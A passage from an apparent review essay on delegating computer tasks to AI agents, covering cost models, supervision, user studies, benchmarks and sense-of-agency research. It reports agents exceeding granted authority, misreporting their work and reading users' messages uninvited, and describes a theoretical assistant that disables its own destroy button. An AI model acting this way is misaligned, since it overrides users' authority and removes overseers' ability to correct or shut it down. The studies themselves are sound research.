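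Sorting the 2,000 photographs by hand took 167 minutes. Suppose the agent needs 5 minutes of instruction and misfiles 60 pictures. The owner finds half of those in a 20-minute check and takes half a minute to move each one. For each one missed, the owner later spends two minutes searching. The agent also removes 300 apparent duplicates, but 1% of these, or three pictures, are the only copy. The owner can restore a picture from the Trash in a minute, but would work an hour to get back one that is permanently gone.

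| Cost in minutes | By hand | Agent, using the Trash | Agent, deleting permanently, 1% wrong | Agent, deleting permanently, 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the job | 167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stating it | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking it | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Repairing errors | 0 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Bearing errors | 0 | 60 | 240 | 78 |
| **Total** | **167** | **103** | **280** | **118** |

Delegating file deletion to an agent saves an hour if the deleted files go to the Trash, where the user can recover them. If deletion is permanent, using the same agent is far worse than doing the job by hand. An agent that makes a tenth as many wrong deletions is worth using even without the Trash.

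The last column assumes that wrong deletions happen one at a time, but a single command in a script can wipe an entire folder. If each lost picture counts as an hour, the owner would lose 120,000 minutes if all 2,000 were deleted. If that happens in one job out of 1,000, it adds an average of 120 minutes per job, and doing the job by hand is better again. At one in 10,000, it adds only 12 minutes, and the agent is better. The owner won't learn from experience which rate applies, because even at one disaster in 1,000 jobs, fifty jobs in a row would go cleanly 95% of the time.

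Huang and colleagues also show that small improvements in an agent can abruptly change how people behave. Suppose the agent now misfiles only 28 pictures. A 20-minute check finds 14 of them and saves a minute and a half on each, or 21 minutes in total, so it is just worth doing. If the agent improves to 26 errors, the check saves only 19.5 minutes, and a sensible owner skips it. The owner saves a little time but ends up with 26 misfiled pictures instead of 14. Huang and colleagues are mainly concerned with employers, who bear some of the loss when workers stop checking. In a household, the loss may fall on whoever goes looking for the pictures.

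The effort of checking varies a great deal between tasks. To score their coding assistants, Ellis and colleagues assumed that reading text is a fifth as hard as writing it. That may be reasonable for short suggestions, but it is optimistic for a long job with an unreliable agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who complained that watching over the agent made the work take several times longer than doing it alone. For deletions, a check is also useful only if it happens beforehand. Permission prompts meet that condition if people read them, and we can learn whether they do only from records of real use.

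### Instructions that leave things out

Many errors start with the instruction, although the equation treats them as a property of the agent. Placing each of 2,000 photographs in one of 40 folders involves about 10,600 bits of choice, and a person who drags them one by one makes every choice. The instruction "Sort these by event and delete the duplicates" has 45 characters, so it can carry at most about 214 bits, and it actually carries far fewer because English is predictable. The agent has to supply the rest from the dates, the pictures and a general idea of what people mean by an event. The earlier illustration favoured the assistant because it compared one command with one command. Over a whole job, working by hand can put much more of the person's own choice into the result.

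Most of those bits don't matter to the owner, which is why delegation can work. Once it is clear that the wedding pictures belong together, hundreds of placements follow. The trouble comes from the few choices that the owner cares about and nobody could infer.

Economists study a wider version of this as the principal–agent problem, in which a "principal" hands work to an "agent" who has some discretion and whom the principal can't fully observe. An employer, for example, can't write a contract for every situation, so employees may use their discretion for their own ends. The usual remedies are to monitor the work, reward good results or hire someone else. Part of the problem remains even if an AI agent has no ends of its own, because an obedient agent still has to fill the gaps in an instruction. A user can monitor the agent or switch to another, but can't make it more careful by offering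 a bonus. The company that trained the agent has also shaped how it fills those gaps, and the company's interests may differ from the user's.

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to identify 4,367 that described an agent handling delegated work in a way the user hadn't expected. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds, such as exceeding the authority the user had given, misreporting what the agent had done, and spending time and money without making progress. They showed scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe ones as the hardest to notice.

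If *c*, the share of errors caught, is lowest where *L*, the loss from a missed error, is highest, then a quick check is least likely to catch the most harmful errors, and using an average for each variable makes delegation look safer than it is. However, the finding concerns what users believe about noticing failures, not how many they caught. The posts also came largely from communities of programmers and AI enthusiasts, who may report dramatic failures more readily than dull ones.

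The same paper cites a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating when an agent went beyond what they had authorised, even if they rated the final result a success. A user can thus lose authority without losing precision. For example, they might get exactly the folders they wanted but object that the agent read their messages to work out who was at the party.

### Supervision without practice

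Handing over the steps leaves the user to supervise, which is harder than it sounds. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must watch the system and take over when it fails, which is when the plant is behaving strangely and the job needs more skill than usual. But skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may have become an inexperienced one.

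Operators also lose knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel when the alarm sounds. Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

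Nobody trains the owner of a photograph collection. After a year of successful tidying, they may have to work out what a script has done to 2,000 files without remembering where the dates are stored or what the folders used to look like. In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. He describes an "open-loop gap", in which an agent may make hundreds of decisions before the user sees anything, and proposes checkpoints at which the agent shows how it has divided up the goal before it proceeds. He also writes that delegation doesn't reduce the mental load of a task but turns it into a burden of monitoring. That is too strong as a general claim, since in the photograph example a 20-minute check replaces nearly three hours of work.

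Bainbridge's argument applies less well to home computing in two other respects. Most takeovers aren't urgent, because someone organizing a folder of pictures has time to think, unlike someone operating a reactor or an aircraft. The user can also do much of the checking after the agent has finished, by counting files or looking through the folders, which is easier than following each decision as it happens. Both advantages disappear when the action is irreversible. Bainbridge's point about fading skill also assumes that the person had the skill to begin with. Someone who never knew how to write a script can't lose that skill, although they may never learn it. How much skill computer users actually lose is an empirical question.

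### Which losses better AI should shrink

As agents improve, they should make fewer clumsy mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, running a faulty script or treating a full folder as empty. Fewer mistakes would lower *p* in the capacity formula and *q* in the cost equation. An agent could also do more to make its work reversible, such as copying a folder before changing it, although the copy takes up storage and someone has to keep it.

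Better agents should also misread users less, but only up to a point. They can guess more of what the user means, and they can recognise when they don't know and ask. To learn a preference that the request left out, an agent needs either more answers from the user, which uses up some of the time that delegation saved, or more access to their messages, calendar and habits, which reduces their privacy.

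Checking an agent's work may not get easier as agents improve. An agent could help by presenting its work well, for example by showing each deleted picture beside the copy it kept. But more capable agents will also take on larger jobs, and a user who can check 300 deletions may not manage 30,000. A second AI system can do the checking, which helps if its errors differ from the first one's. The user then has to decide how far to trust the checker, a problem similar to the one Bainbridge raised by asking who would notice when the alarm system stopped working.

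Users may even become less independent as agents improve, since a reliable assistant gives them less reason to practise and companies less reason to maintain the menus. Heitzig and Potham hope that an assistant designed to increase human power would teach people useful skills. They concede that reducing dependence on the assistant would take extra design, such as making it plan for a small chance that it will start to act at random or even against its users.

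Making an agent more accurate doesn't give the user more authority, since even a perfectly accurate one can run under defaults its maker chose. In a theoretical analysis, Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant whose only aim is to preserve human power, and which can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most settings it leaves the pause button working, unless it expects the user to press it too often or the user relies heavily on its help. But it disables the destroy button, because destroying the assistant would permanently take away the power its help gives the user. The user then has more power than before by the chosen measure, but can no longer get rid of the assistant.

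## Experiments that compare doing a task with delegating it

The cost equation compares the effort of delegating a job with the effort of doing it by hand. Few experiments make this comparison, because most give every participant an agent and vary only how much people can interfere with it. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) included a group with no assistant.

### Fewer clicks in the same time

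The researchers built a small content-management system, the sort of website an office uses to manage posts, user accounts and permissions. Seventy-three undergraduates did the same 16 tasks in the same order. Six tasks involved looking something up, such as how many users had a certain nationality. Four involved creating a record, three involved changing one, and three involved deleting one. One group of 23 students had only the graphical interface. A second group of 25 also had a chat assistant and could choose whether to use it. A third group of 25 had the same assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

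The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model that the researchers chose partly for its speed and low cost. It called the site's functions directly instead of operating the screen. After each successful action, the site opened the page that showed the result, so a student who asked for a profile change saw the changed profile.

| Average per task | Graphical interface only | Free choice | Told to prefer the assistant |
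|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |
| Page changes | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 |
| Scrolls | 10.50 | 7.87 | 8.44 |
| Time in seconds | 48.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |

All three groups differed significantly in clicks, but not in time (*p* = 0.772). This makes a large time saving on tasks like these unlikely, though a modest difference in speed could easily go undetected with groups of about 25.

That isn't surprising, because each task took under a minute by hand. The measured time included wording requests and waiting for the model, which probably used up much of the time students saved by not clicking. Sorting 2,000 photographs is different because one sentence can replace thousands of repeated actions. None of the 16 tasks involved much repetition, so the study provides little evidence about large jobs.

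Timing for each task stopped when the site received the correct action, and timing for the next started immediately, so any time a student spent checking a result counted towards the next task. None of the measures counts mistakes, so if the assistant deleted the wrong post and then the right one, the log would show only a slightly slower task.

Students who were told to prefer the assistant made 43% fewer clicks than those without one. The assistant narrowed what Hutchins and colleagues call the gulf of execution, the gap between a user's goal and the actions needed to reach it. But the log didn't count keystrokes, so typing a request added almost nothing to the measured effort. The assistant also did little to expand what students could do, since they could do every task by hand.

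Clicks are also an ambiguous measure of control. Some are only labour, such as clicking through three menus to find a delete button, and few people would miss them. But opening a post to check that it is the right one before deleting it gives the user some control over the result. An assistant that removed only the first kind of click would be a clear improvement, but you can't tell from the total number of clicks which kind it removed.

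### What people delegate

Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but the differences between operations weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). Students sent an average of 0.39 messages per task when looking something up, 0.35 when creating something, 0.25 when changing something and 0.39 when deleting something.

People may still care what an agent deletes, since the posts and accounts in this experiment belonged to a practice website and the instructions told students to delete them. Someone who would let an assistant delete a fictional user might hesitate to let it delete their own photographs. The message count is also a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge, because a careful student might send two messages about a deletion where a careless one sends one.

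The stronger finding is that some students used the assistant repeatedly while others hardly used it. Differences between students accounted for roughly half of the variation in messages (an intraclass correlation of 0.50). Telling students to rely on the assistant raised average use only modestly and left most of these differences in place. Dizon and colleagues suspect that a lasting tendency to trust machines explains the differences, but they gave no questionnaire that could test this.

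If that pattern holds elsewhere, the same assistant will greatly change some users' control and barely change others', so an average across them will not describe either group. The pattern also weakens the case for relying on users to hold back when an action is dangerous. Dizon and colleagues recommend that assistants provide previews, confirmations and undo at least as strong as those in the graphical interface.

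### Checking the plan and checking the steps

In other experiments, all participants delegate the task, and researchers study how much they should supervise. For *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Some could review each action before it ran and approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people, who could do both, only edit the plan, only review actions, or do neither.

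The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old, and worked in a simulation with no real money. The researchers picked three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was sound. They asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The trust figures below come from the group that could not change anything.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct: no involvement | Correct: edited plan | Correct: reviewed actions | Correct: both |
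|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| **Average** | | | **54%** | **47%** | **53%** | **56%** |

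The averages are close because user involvement improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people did it. Reviewing the actions didn't help anyone, because the second transaction never came up for approval and reviewers had no way to add it. Approval steps let users stop wrong actions but do little to help them notice missing ones.

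In the alarm task, participants' edits made a perfect plan significantly worse. The request may partly explain this, because it was for weekday alarms at 7:30 a.m. with Thursday's moved to 8 p.m., which a sensible person could take for a mistake and correct. Participants were also carrying out somebody else's wishes, and the researchers had fixed the right answer in advance, so the experiment can't show the main benefit of editing a plan in ordinary life, which is that users can add something only they know.

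The Japan trip had the opposite problem. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the agent's actions significantly raised the success rate, from 6% to 23%. He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. That conclusion relies heavily on this one task, in which more than three-quarters of the people who reviewed the actions still got a wrong result.

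### Plausible plans

The currency task is the clearest example of how a convincing plan can mislead. Among participants who could not change anything, 89% trusted the plan, though it never produced the right result. He et al. attribute this to the plans' plausibility, since they were neatly structured, covered most of the request and looked finished. One participant said they had mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

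The other tasks complicate this, because even people who judged a plan accurately could infer little about what the agent would do with it. Experts marked down the credit-card plan because it might lead the agent to take a wrong action, but the agent got the right result 78% of the time when it carried out the plan without help. The 79% of people who trusted that plan were therefore not unreasonable. In the Japan task, experts rated the plan as perfect and 81% of people trusted it, but the result was nearly always wrong.

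A plan shows what the agent intends to do, but the user also needs to know what it has done. The plan for the photographs might read "remove exact duplicates, keeping the sharper copy", which a user would have little reason to object to, and the script could still treat a full folder as an empty one. He and colleagues looked at 717 runs that started from a perfect plan, and 235 of them still gave wrong results. Nearly half of these failures came from wrong details, such as a wrong value in an action, and nearly as many came from the agent failing to produce a valid action.

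All three flawed plans were for tasks that people considered high-risk, and all three sound plans were for low-risk tasks. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of higher stakes. But people didn't distrust the flawed plans even when money seemed to be at risk, so carelessness about trivial tasks is a less likely explanation.

Supervision also took effort. Taking part in planning raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and taking part in execution raised effort. These are the burdens of checking and repair in the earlier equation, and people bore them whether or not the plan needed repair.

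### Answering questions instead of editing plans

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tasks that left more to personal taste. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added a planning feature to Excel's assistant. Twenty-four regular spreadsheet users each did one task with an agent that started work immediately and another with an agent that planned first. Half made a personal budget and a schedule, and half chose a holiday and a film from large tables.

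The planning agent asked questions, then showed a plan of up to seven short steps. Users could edit the plan in a separate pane or run only part of it. Hardly anyone used the pane. Two people edited the plan there, six ran part of it, and only ten changed the first plan in any way, including by chat. Yet 14 praised being able to edit or reorder the steps, and people generally felt better able to steer this version.

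Participants used the questions far more, answering 88 of 99. Replies to questions made up 44% of what they told the planning agent about their wishes. Only 14% came after the agent had changed the spreadsheet, compared with 41% for the agent that started immediately. Asking first also cut the turns people spent correcting the spreadsheet from 2.2 to 1.4, but the whole job took 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8.

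It is easier to say whether a budget should cover a month or a year than to notice that a seven-step plan assumes a month. In the photograph job, asking the user whether near-identical shots count as duplicates would probably help more than showing a full plan that mentions duplicates in step four.

Still, the finished spreadsheets were similar. People mentioned about the same number of new wishes with either agent (6.5 and 6.4), and only the timing differed. The difference in timing is an advantage when early mistakes are hard to undo, but mistakes in a spreadsheet are usually easy to undo. The study was also small, and participants saw a demonstration of the planning features, which may have made the version with those features look better.

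The option to edit can be worth having even when few people use it, as long as those few need it. However, in an experiment with robots, *SHRIMP* (2026) found that letting people edit the steps of a plan, rather than only showing them the plan, raised their workload but also made them feel more in control.

### Where first-time users lost track

Participants in these experiments were told how planning and approval worked. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed people using commercial agents with much less help. Thirty-one people who had never used an agent attempted 62 tasks with OpenAI's Operator or with Manus, another general-purpose agent. They had 20 minutes for each task, which was to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a talk, or work out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

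No participants did the same tasks by hand, so the study can't show whether agents gave people more or less control than they had before. It does show in detail where control broke down. Most participants liked the agents and generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy.

Problems often began with the first request. Some people meant to give the agent one step at a time, but it treated the first step as the whole job and started work. Others came to think the opening message had to be perfect, because they expected a long wait and a lot of unwanted output if it wasn't. One person asked for slides about bats and got pictures with almost no text. These would suit an expert who could talk over them, but the person wasn't an expert and hadn't thought to say so.

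Participants had trouble following the agent as it worked. Manus produced a running log faster than people could read it, and some didn't understand entries such as "clicking element". Several ignored the log and waited for the result. Others wanted to follow but couldn't find the important moments among pages of identical text. The agents also used unfamiliar tools. One participant who saw web code appear during the slide task became less confident that the slides would come out right.

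Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator often froze without a message, and some users didn't realise that anything had failed. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and reworded their requests as if the agent had misunderstood. The interviewer had to step in. Users can't make good use of a stop button if they can't tell whether the agent is working, waiting or broken.

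Operator prompted people to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then return control to the agent. Some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

People also had trouble making small adjustments. One wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. Manus accepted new instructions while it worked, but some people didn't notice this and others feared that a new message would make it lose its place. For one participant, getting Manus to remove a block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides, though deleting that text in a graphical slide editor takes a click and a keypress. Several people decided that starting again would be easier than asking for a correction.

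In the interviews, agents commonly produced a whole result faster than people could have themselves, but gave them poor control over the details and made the last small changes harder. An agent that delivered an ordinary editable file would avoid much of this problem, because the user could make those changes directly.

### Stopping, redirecting and undoing

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, tested an interface meant to fix several of these faults. In their example, a briefing moves by one day, so the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. Their system, TaskVM, lists what the user wants changed, what must stay as it is, and what the applications currently show. A separate model checks fresh screenshots, so the agent doesn't check its own work. The interface also marks whether each action can be reversed, can only be compensated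 for, or is permanent.

Thirty-seven people, mostly students and researchers, used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. To keep the comparison fair, both interfaces replayed recorded agent runs, with the same errors at the same moments. Eleven people rolled back the agent's work at least once with TaskVM, compared with two with chat. People chose to make most of those rollbacks, in tasks whose script didn't ask for one. Participants also rated their power to stop and redirect the agent higher with TaskVM, at 5.68 out of 7, than with chat, at 4.43.

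Their interventions were no more successful. With each interface, 12 of 35 scored attempts succeeded at the point where they had to step in, and 18 of 35 succeeded by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues treat the equal results as a sign that neither interface had easier tests. The results also mean that the better controls didn't measurably improve what people achieved.

These figures are also odd because nobody succeeded with both interfaces. If success with one were independent of success with the other, about nine people should have done so by the end of the task. The schedule of tasks or the scoring may have decided many of the outcomes, in which case the equal totals are weak evidence about either interface. The rollback counts are better evidence because people weren't scored on rollbacks.

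Besides rolling back an agent's work, a user can take over for a while and then hand the task back. How the agent resumes affects how much the user has to explain. Operator prompts users to describe what they changed. According to *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a research system called CowPilot instead takes the user's recorded actions into account when it continues a web task.

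*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) proposes useful measures for such cases. Intervention intensity is the number of steps the person takes divided by the number the agent takes. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again. Someone who takes six steps to the agent's 30, and returns control after two of three interventions, has an intensity of 0.2 and a handback rate of 67%. A low intensity with a high handback rate suggests small corrections. A low handback rate may mean that people gave up on the agent or that they preferred to finish the job themselves.

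### What better models could change

Agents have improved a lot since most of these experiments. The usual benchmark is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real operating systems in which an agent reads the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. A corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified in March 2026, above the human score of 72.4%. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* and a table from R&D World (2026) give scores for other models.

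| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Relation to the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | Newer than GPT-3.5-turbo and Operator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.1% | Related to the Flash-Lite model in Dizon and colleagues' study |
| People | 72.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | Successor to the model in Kumar and colleagues' study |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Among the top scores by June 2026 |

OSWorld is only loosely comparable to Dizon and colleagues' study, because it mostly tests reading a screen, which the study's assistant never had to do. Digitalic also reports cautions from the research group Epoch AI that many of the tasks take fewer than ten steps and that an agent can do a good share of them with scripts or typed commands. This makes OSWorld a weaker test of clicking, but not of whether an agent can complete a task such as sorting a folder.

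Agents score lower on harder tests. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and the failures across models included wrong clicks and actions that served no subgoal. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that on this newer version of OSWorld, an agent called Sai scored 73% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 63%. In late November, *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis) described a test across six kinds of system, including phones, in which agents still fell well short of people on long jobs.

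The newest models have been tested on business tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

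Better models could overturn the findings that depend on agents' errors. A current agent should rarely leave out one of two currency transactions, and should freeze and invent things less often than Operator and Manus did. Delegation saved no time in these experiments, but it could with better models, at least for longer tasks. For a task that takes 48 seconds by hand, typing the request will remain a large part of the time needed to delegate it, however good the model is.

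Whether users should edit plans depends on how often the plans are wrong. The study by He and colleagues used tasks chosen so that half the plans were flawed. Suppose users notice one flawed plan in ten. If half of all plans are flawed, 45 in every 100 go ahead with an unnoticed flaw. If one in 20 is flawed, only four or five do. A better model can protect users even if they get no better at checking. But more of the plans they edit would also be sound, and they could spoil those, as people did with the alarms, so asking everyone to edit every plan would make less sense as models improve.

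Some of the other problems have little to do with the model. "Take Over" is a confusing label for "please sign in", and a log that runs too fast to read is hard to follow even if every entry is correct. An agent can't know that someone isn't an expert on bats unless it asks or finds out some other way. The differences between people in Dizon and colleagues' study might shrink if everyone came to trust agents equally, but the data don't show that better performance would lead to equal trust.

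The samples limit how far these results apply to ordinary users. Students and frequent AI users may find agents easier to use than most people do, and may also need them less, because they can already find their way around a website. None of these experiments compared working by hand with using an agent on people's own files, where a mistake would matter to them. An experiment on the photograph job could make that comparison using copies of each person's collection, and measure how many pictures were lost as well as the number of clicks.

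## Whether people feel in control

In the TaskVM experiment, people rated their power to redirect the agent higher than they did with ordinary chat, but their interventions succeeded no more often. Psychologists have studied the feeling of control for decades and have a way to measure it without asking people what they feel.

### How researchers measure the feeling

Researchers can ask people to rate how much control they felt, but people give these ratings after the event, when they have had time to reason about who did what. An indirect measure uses how people perceive time. When someone deliberately presses a button and a beep follows, they usually judge the gap between press and beep as shorter than it was. If a mechanical arm pushes their finger onto the button, they tend to judge the gap as longer. Psychologists call the shortening intentional binding, and many treat it as a sign that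 the person feels they caused the beep.

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, measured it with a small clock on the screen, whose hand went round once every 2.56 seconds. The procedure has three parts:

1. The person presses a button that does nothing and reports where the hand was pointing. In separate trials, the computer beeps by itself and they report the time of the beep. These reports show how inaccurate they are to begin with.
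2. The press now causes a beep a quarter of a second later, and the person reports the time of one or the other.
3. The researchers work out how far the press has shifted towards the beep, and the beep towards the press, and add the two shifts.

Across 18 people, a button press seemed to come 7 milliseconds later than before and the beep that followed it 36 milliseconds earlier, so the gap between them seemed about 43 milliseconds shorter, an effect called binding. When people tapped their own arm instead of the button, binding rose to 109 milliseconds.

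Asking people how long the gap lasted is quicker. Coyle and colleagues consider this method less robust, but they used it to study a computer that helps its user because it lets people look at something other than a clock.

### A helpful mouse and an autopilot

Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit whichever of two targets they liked. Software either left the pointer alone or pulled it towards the nearer target at a mild, medium or high setting. At the high setting, once the pointer left the start area, it travelled to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. A beep followed each hit, and people estimated the delay between the two.

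On average, their estimates were 17 milliseconds too short with no help, 16 milliseconds too short with mild help, 10 milliseconds too long with medium help, and 5 milliseconds too long with high help. Coyle and colleagues found a single drop in felt control, between mild and medium help, and no significant difference between medium and high. They had expected a gradual decline.

People in this experiment kept nearly all their control over the result. They chose the target and the software took over only the aiming. The researchers had designed the task so that the software would almost never mistake which target people wanted. If binding does measure felt control, people can lose the feeling of control while still getting exactly what they chose.

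An autopilot can also make the choice for the person flying. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none expert at flying, on a flight simulator. When another aircraft appeared on their path, changing course took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The researchers varied how many of these steps the system did.

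| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | System | Person | Person |
| Third | System | System | Person |
| Full | System | System | System |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict, and participants estimated how long the delay had been. After nine trials at each level of automation, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each step up in automation, the estimates got longer and the ratings fell, except that automation made no significant difference to estimates of the shortest delay.

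The third level is close to an agent's permission prompt: the system decides what to do, prepares it and waits for a person to press a button. The button press was the same at the first three levels, so people felt less in control because they no longer made the decisions leading up to it. Someone who only approves an agent's steps may therefore feel less responsible for the result than someone who chose them, even though refusing would have stopped the agent.

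### Doubts about what binding measures

Critics doubt that binding has much to do with intention. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes produce it too. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes a rival theory, causal binding, in which people perceive any two events as closer together in time when they infer a common cause. It also describes a virtual-reality study, led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom, that found equally strong binding with and without an intentional action when everything else was closely matched. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reports that when researchers do find an effect of intention, it is rather small.

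Berberian and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that estimates and ratings had an average correlation of −0.84 across the four levels of automation. But any two things that change with automation will correlate across its levels, whether or not one reflects the other. A harder test is whether people who show more binding also report more control. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant relation between binding and a questionnaire about agency, in patients or in healthy people. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found a significant relation when the effect came 200 milliseconds after the action, but not at 400 or 600.

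The mouse experiment probably shows that people perceived a weaker link between their click and the beep as the software did more. It is uncertain whether they also felt less in control, because nobody asked them to rate it. The autopilot experiment is better evidence of this, because participants' ratings of control fell too.

### Telling a computer what to do

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments in which people gave a computer an instruction and watched it act. Neither of the two earlier experiments had people do this.

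In the first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, pressing a key caused a beep, then a synthetic voice spoke a direction, and then a square on the screen moved that way. In half the trials, people chose the direction by pressing an arrow key. In the other half, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. In each trial, they estimated the time between the key press and the beep, the beep and the voice, or the voice and the movement. Their estimates showed binding between the key press and the beep, none between the beep and the voice, and the reverse of binding between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to these results.

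The researchers worried that the beep was an odd intermediary and that people had little reason to care where the square went. For the second experiment, which analyzed data from 47 people, they removed the beep and replaced the square with a small ghost that won or lost ten points depending on whether it went left or right. The error for the gap between key and voice averaged −42 milliseconds, which indicates binding. The error for the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement averaged +31 milliseconds, which wasn't significantly different from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that people instinctively felt they had caused the computer's response to their command but not the final result.

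After each set of 18 trials, people rated how far they felt they had "caused the character to move in the last round", from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). They mostly gave high ratings after using the arrow keys and low ones after using the spacebar, even when the ghost had won them points. These judgements were right, since only the arrow keys determined the direction.

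The claim about instinctive feeling has some weaknesses. People underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of length and analysed the remaining errors. These errors average zero across all the data in the regression. If the regression covered both gaps, as their nearly opposite averages suggest, a negative average for one gap means the other must be positive, and zero no longer means an accurate estimate. The raw errors showed a similar pattern, so people very likely did perceive the first gap as more compressed than the second, but it is harder to conclude that they had no feeling of control over the result at all.

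The second gap also ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, and the participant produced neither. Asking about the time from the key press to the movement would have been a more direct test. No group moved the ghost without the computer's help, so the experiments can't show how much of their feeling of control people lose by delegating.

In these tasks, as with an agent, a person gives a command and something else carries it out, but the tasks differ from using an agent in most other ways. The ghost had only two places to go and reached one of them within about a second. An agent may spend many minutes on 2,000 photographs, far longer than any delay in these experiments, so a researcher couldn't measure binding for the whole job.

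A typed request also falls between the arrow key and the spacebar. With "Sort these by event", the user chooses the rule and the agent decides where to put thousands of pictures. The ratings suggest that the user would feel responsible for the choice to sort by event, but much less responsible for a christening picture that the agent put in the wedding folder. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment gave a command that was specific about some things and vague about others.

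Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add "friction", such as a pause that makes people think about their responsibility for an instruction, but they didn't test this. The friction would have to be more than an extra button, given how little control people still felt at the third level of the autopilot.

### When the feeling is wrong

People can also feel more control than they have. Coyle and colleagues mention that people place higher bets when they start a gamble themselves, although the odds are the same. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer named this kind of mistake the illusion of control.

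Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two co-authors. Each participant wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some sense of control over the experimenter's arms, particularly if they heard instructions for what the arms would do next.

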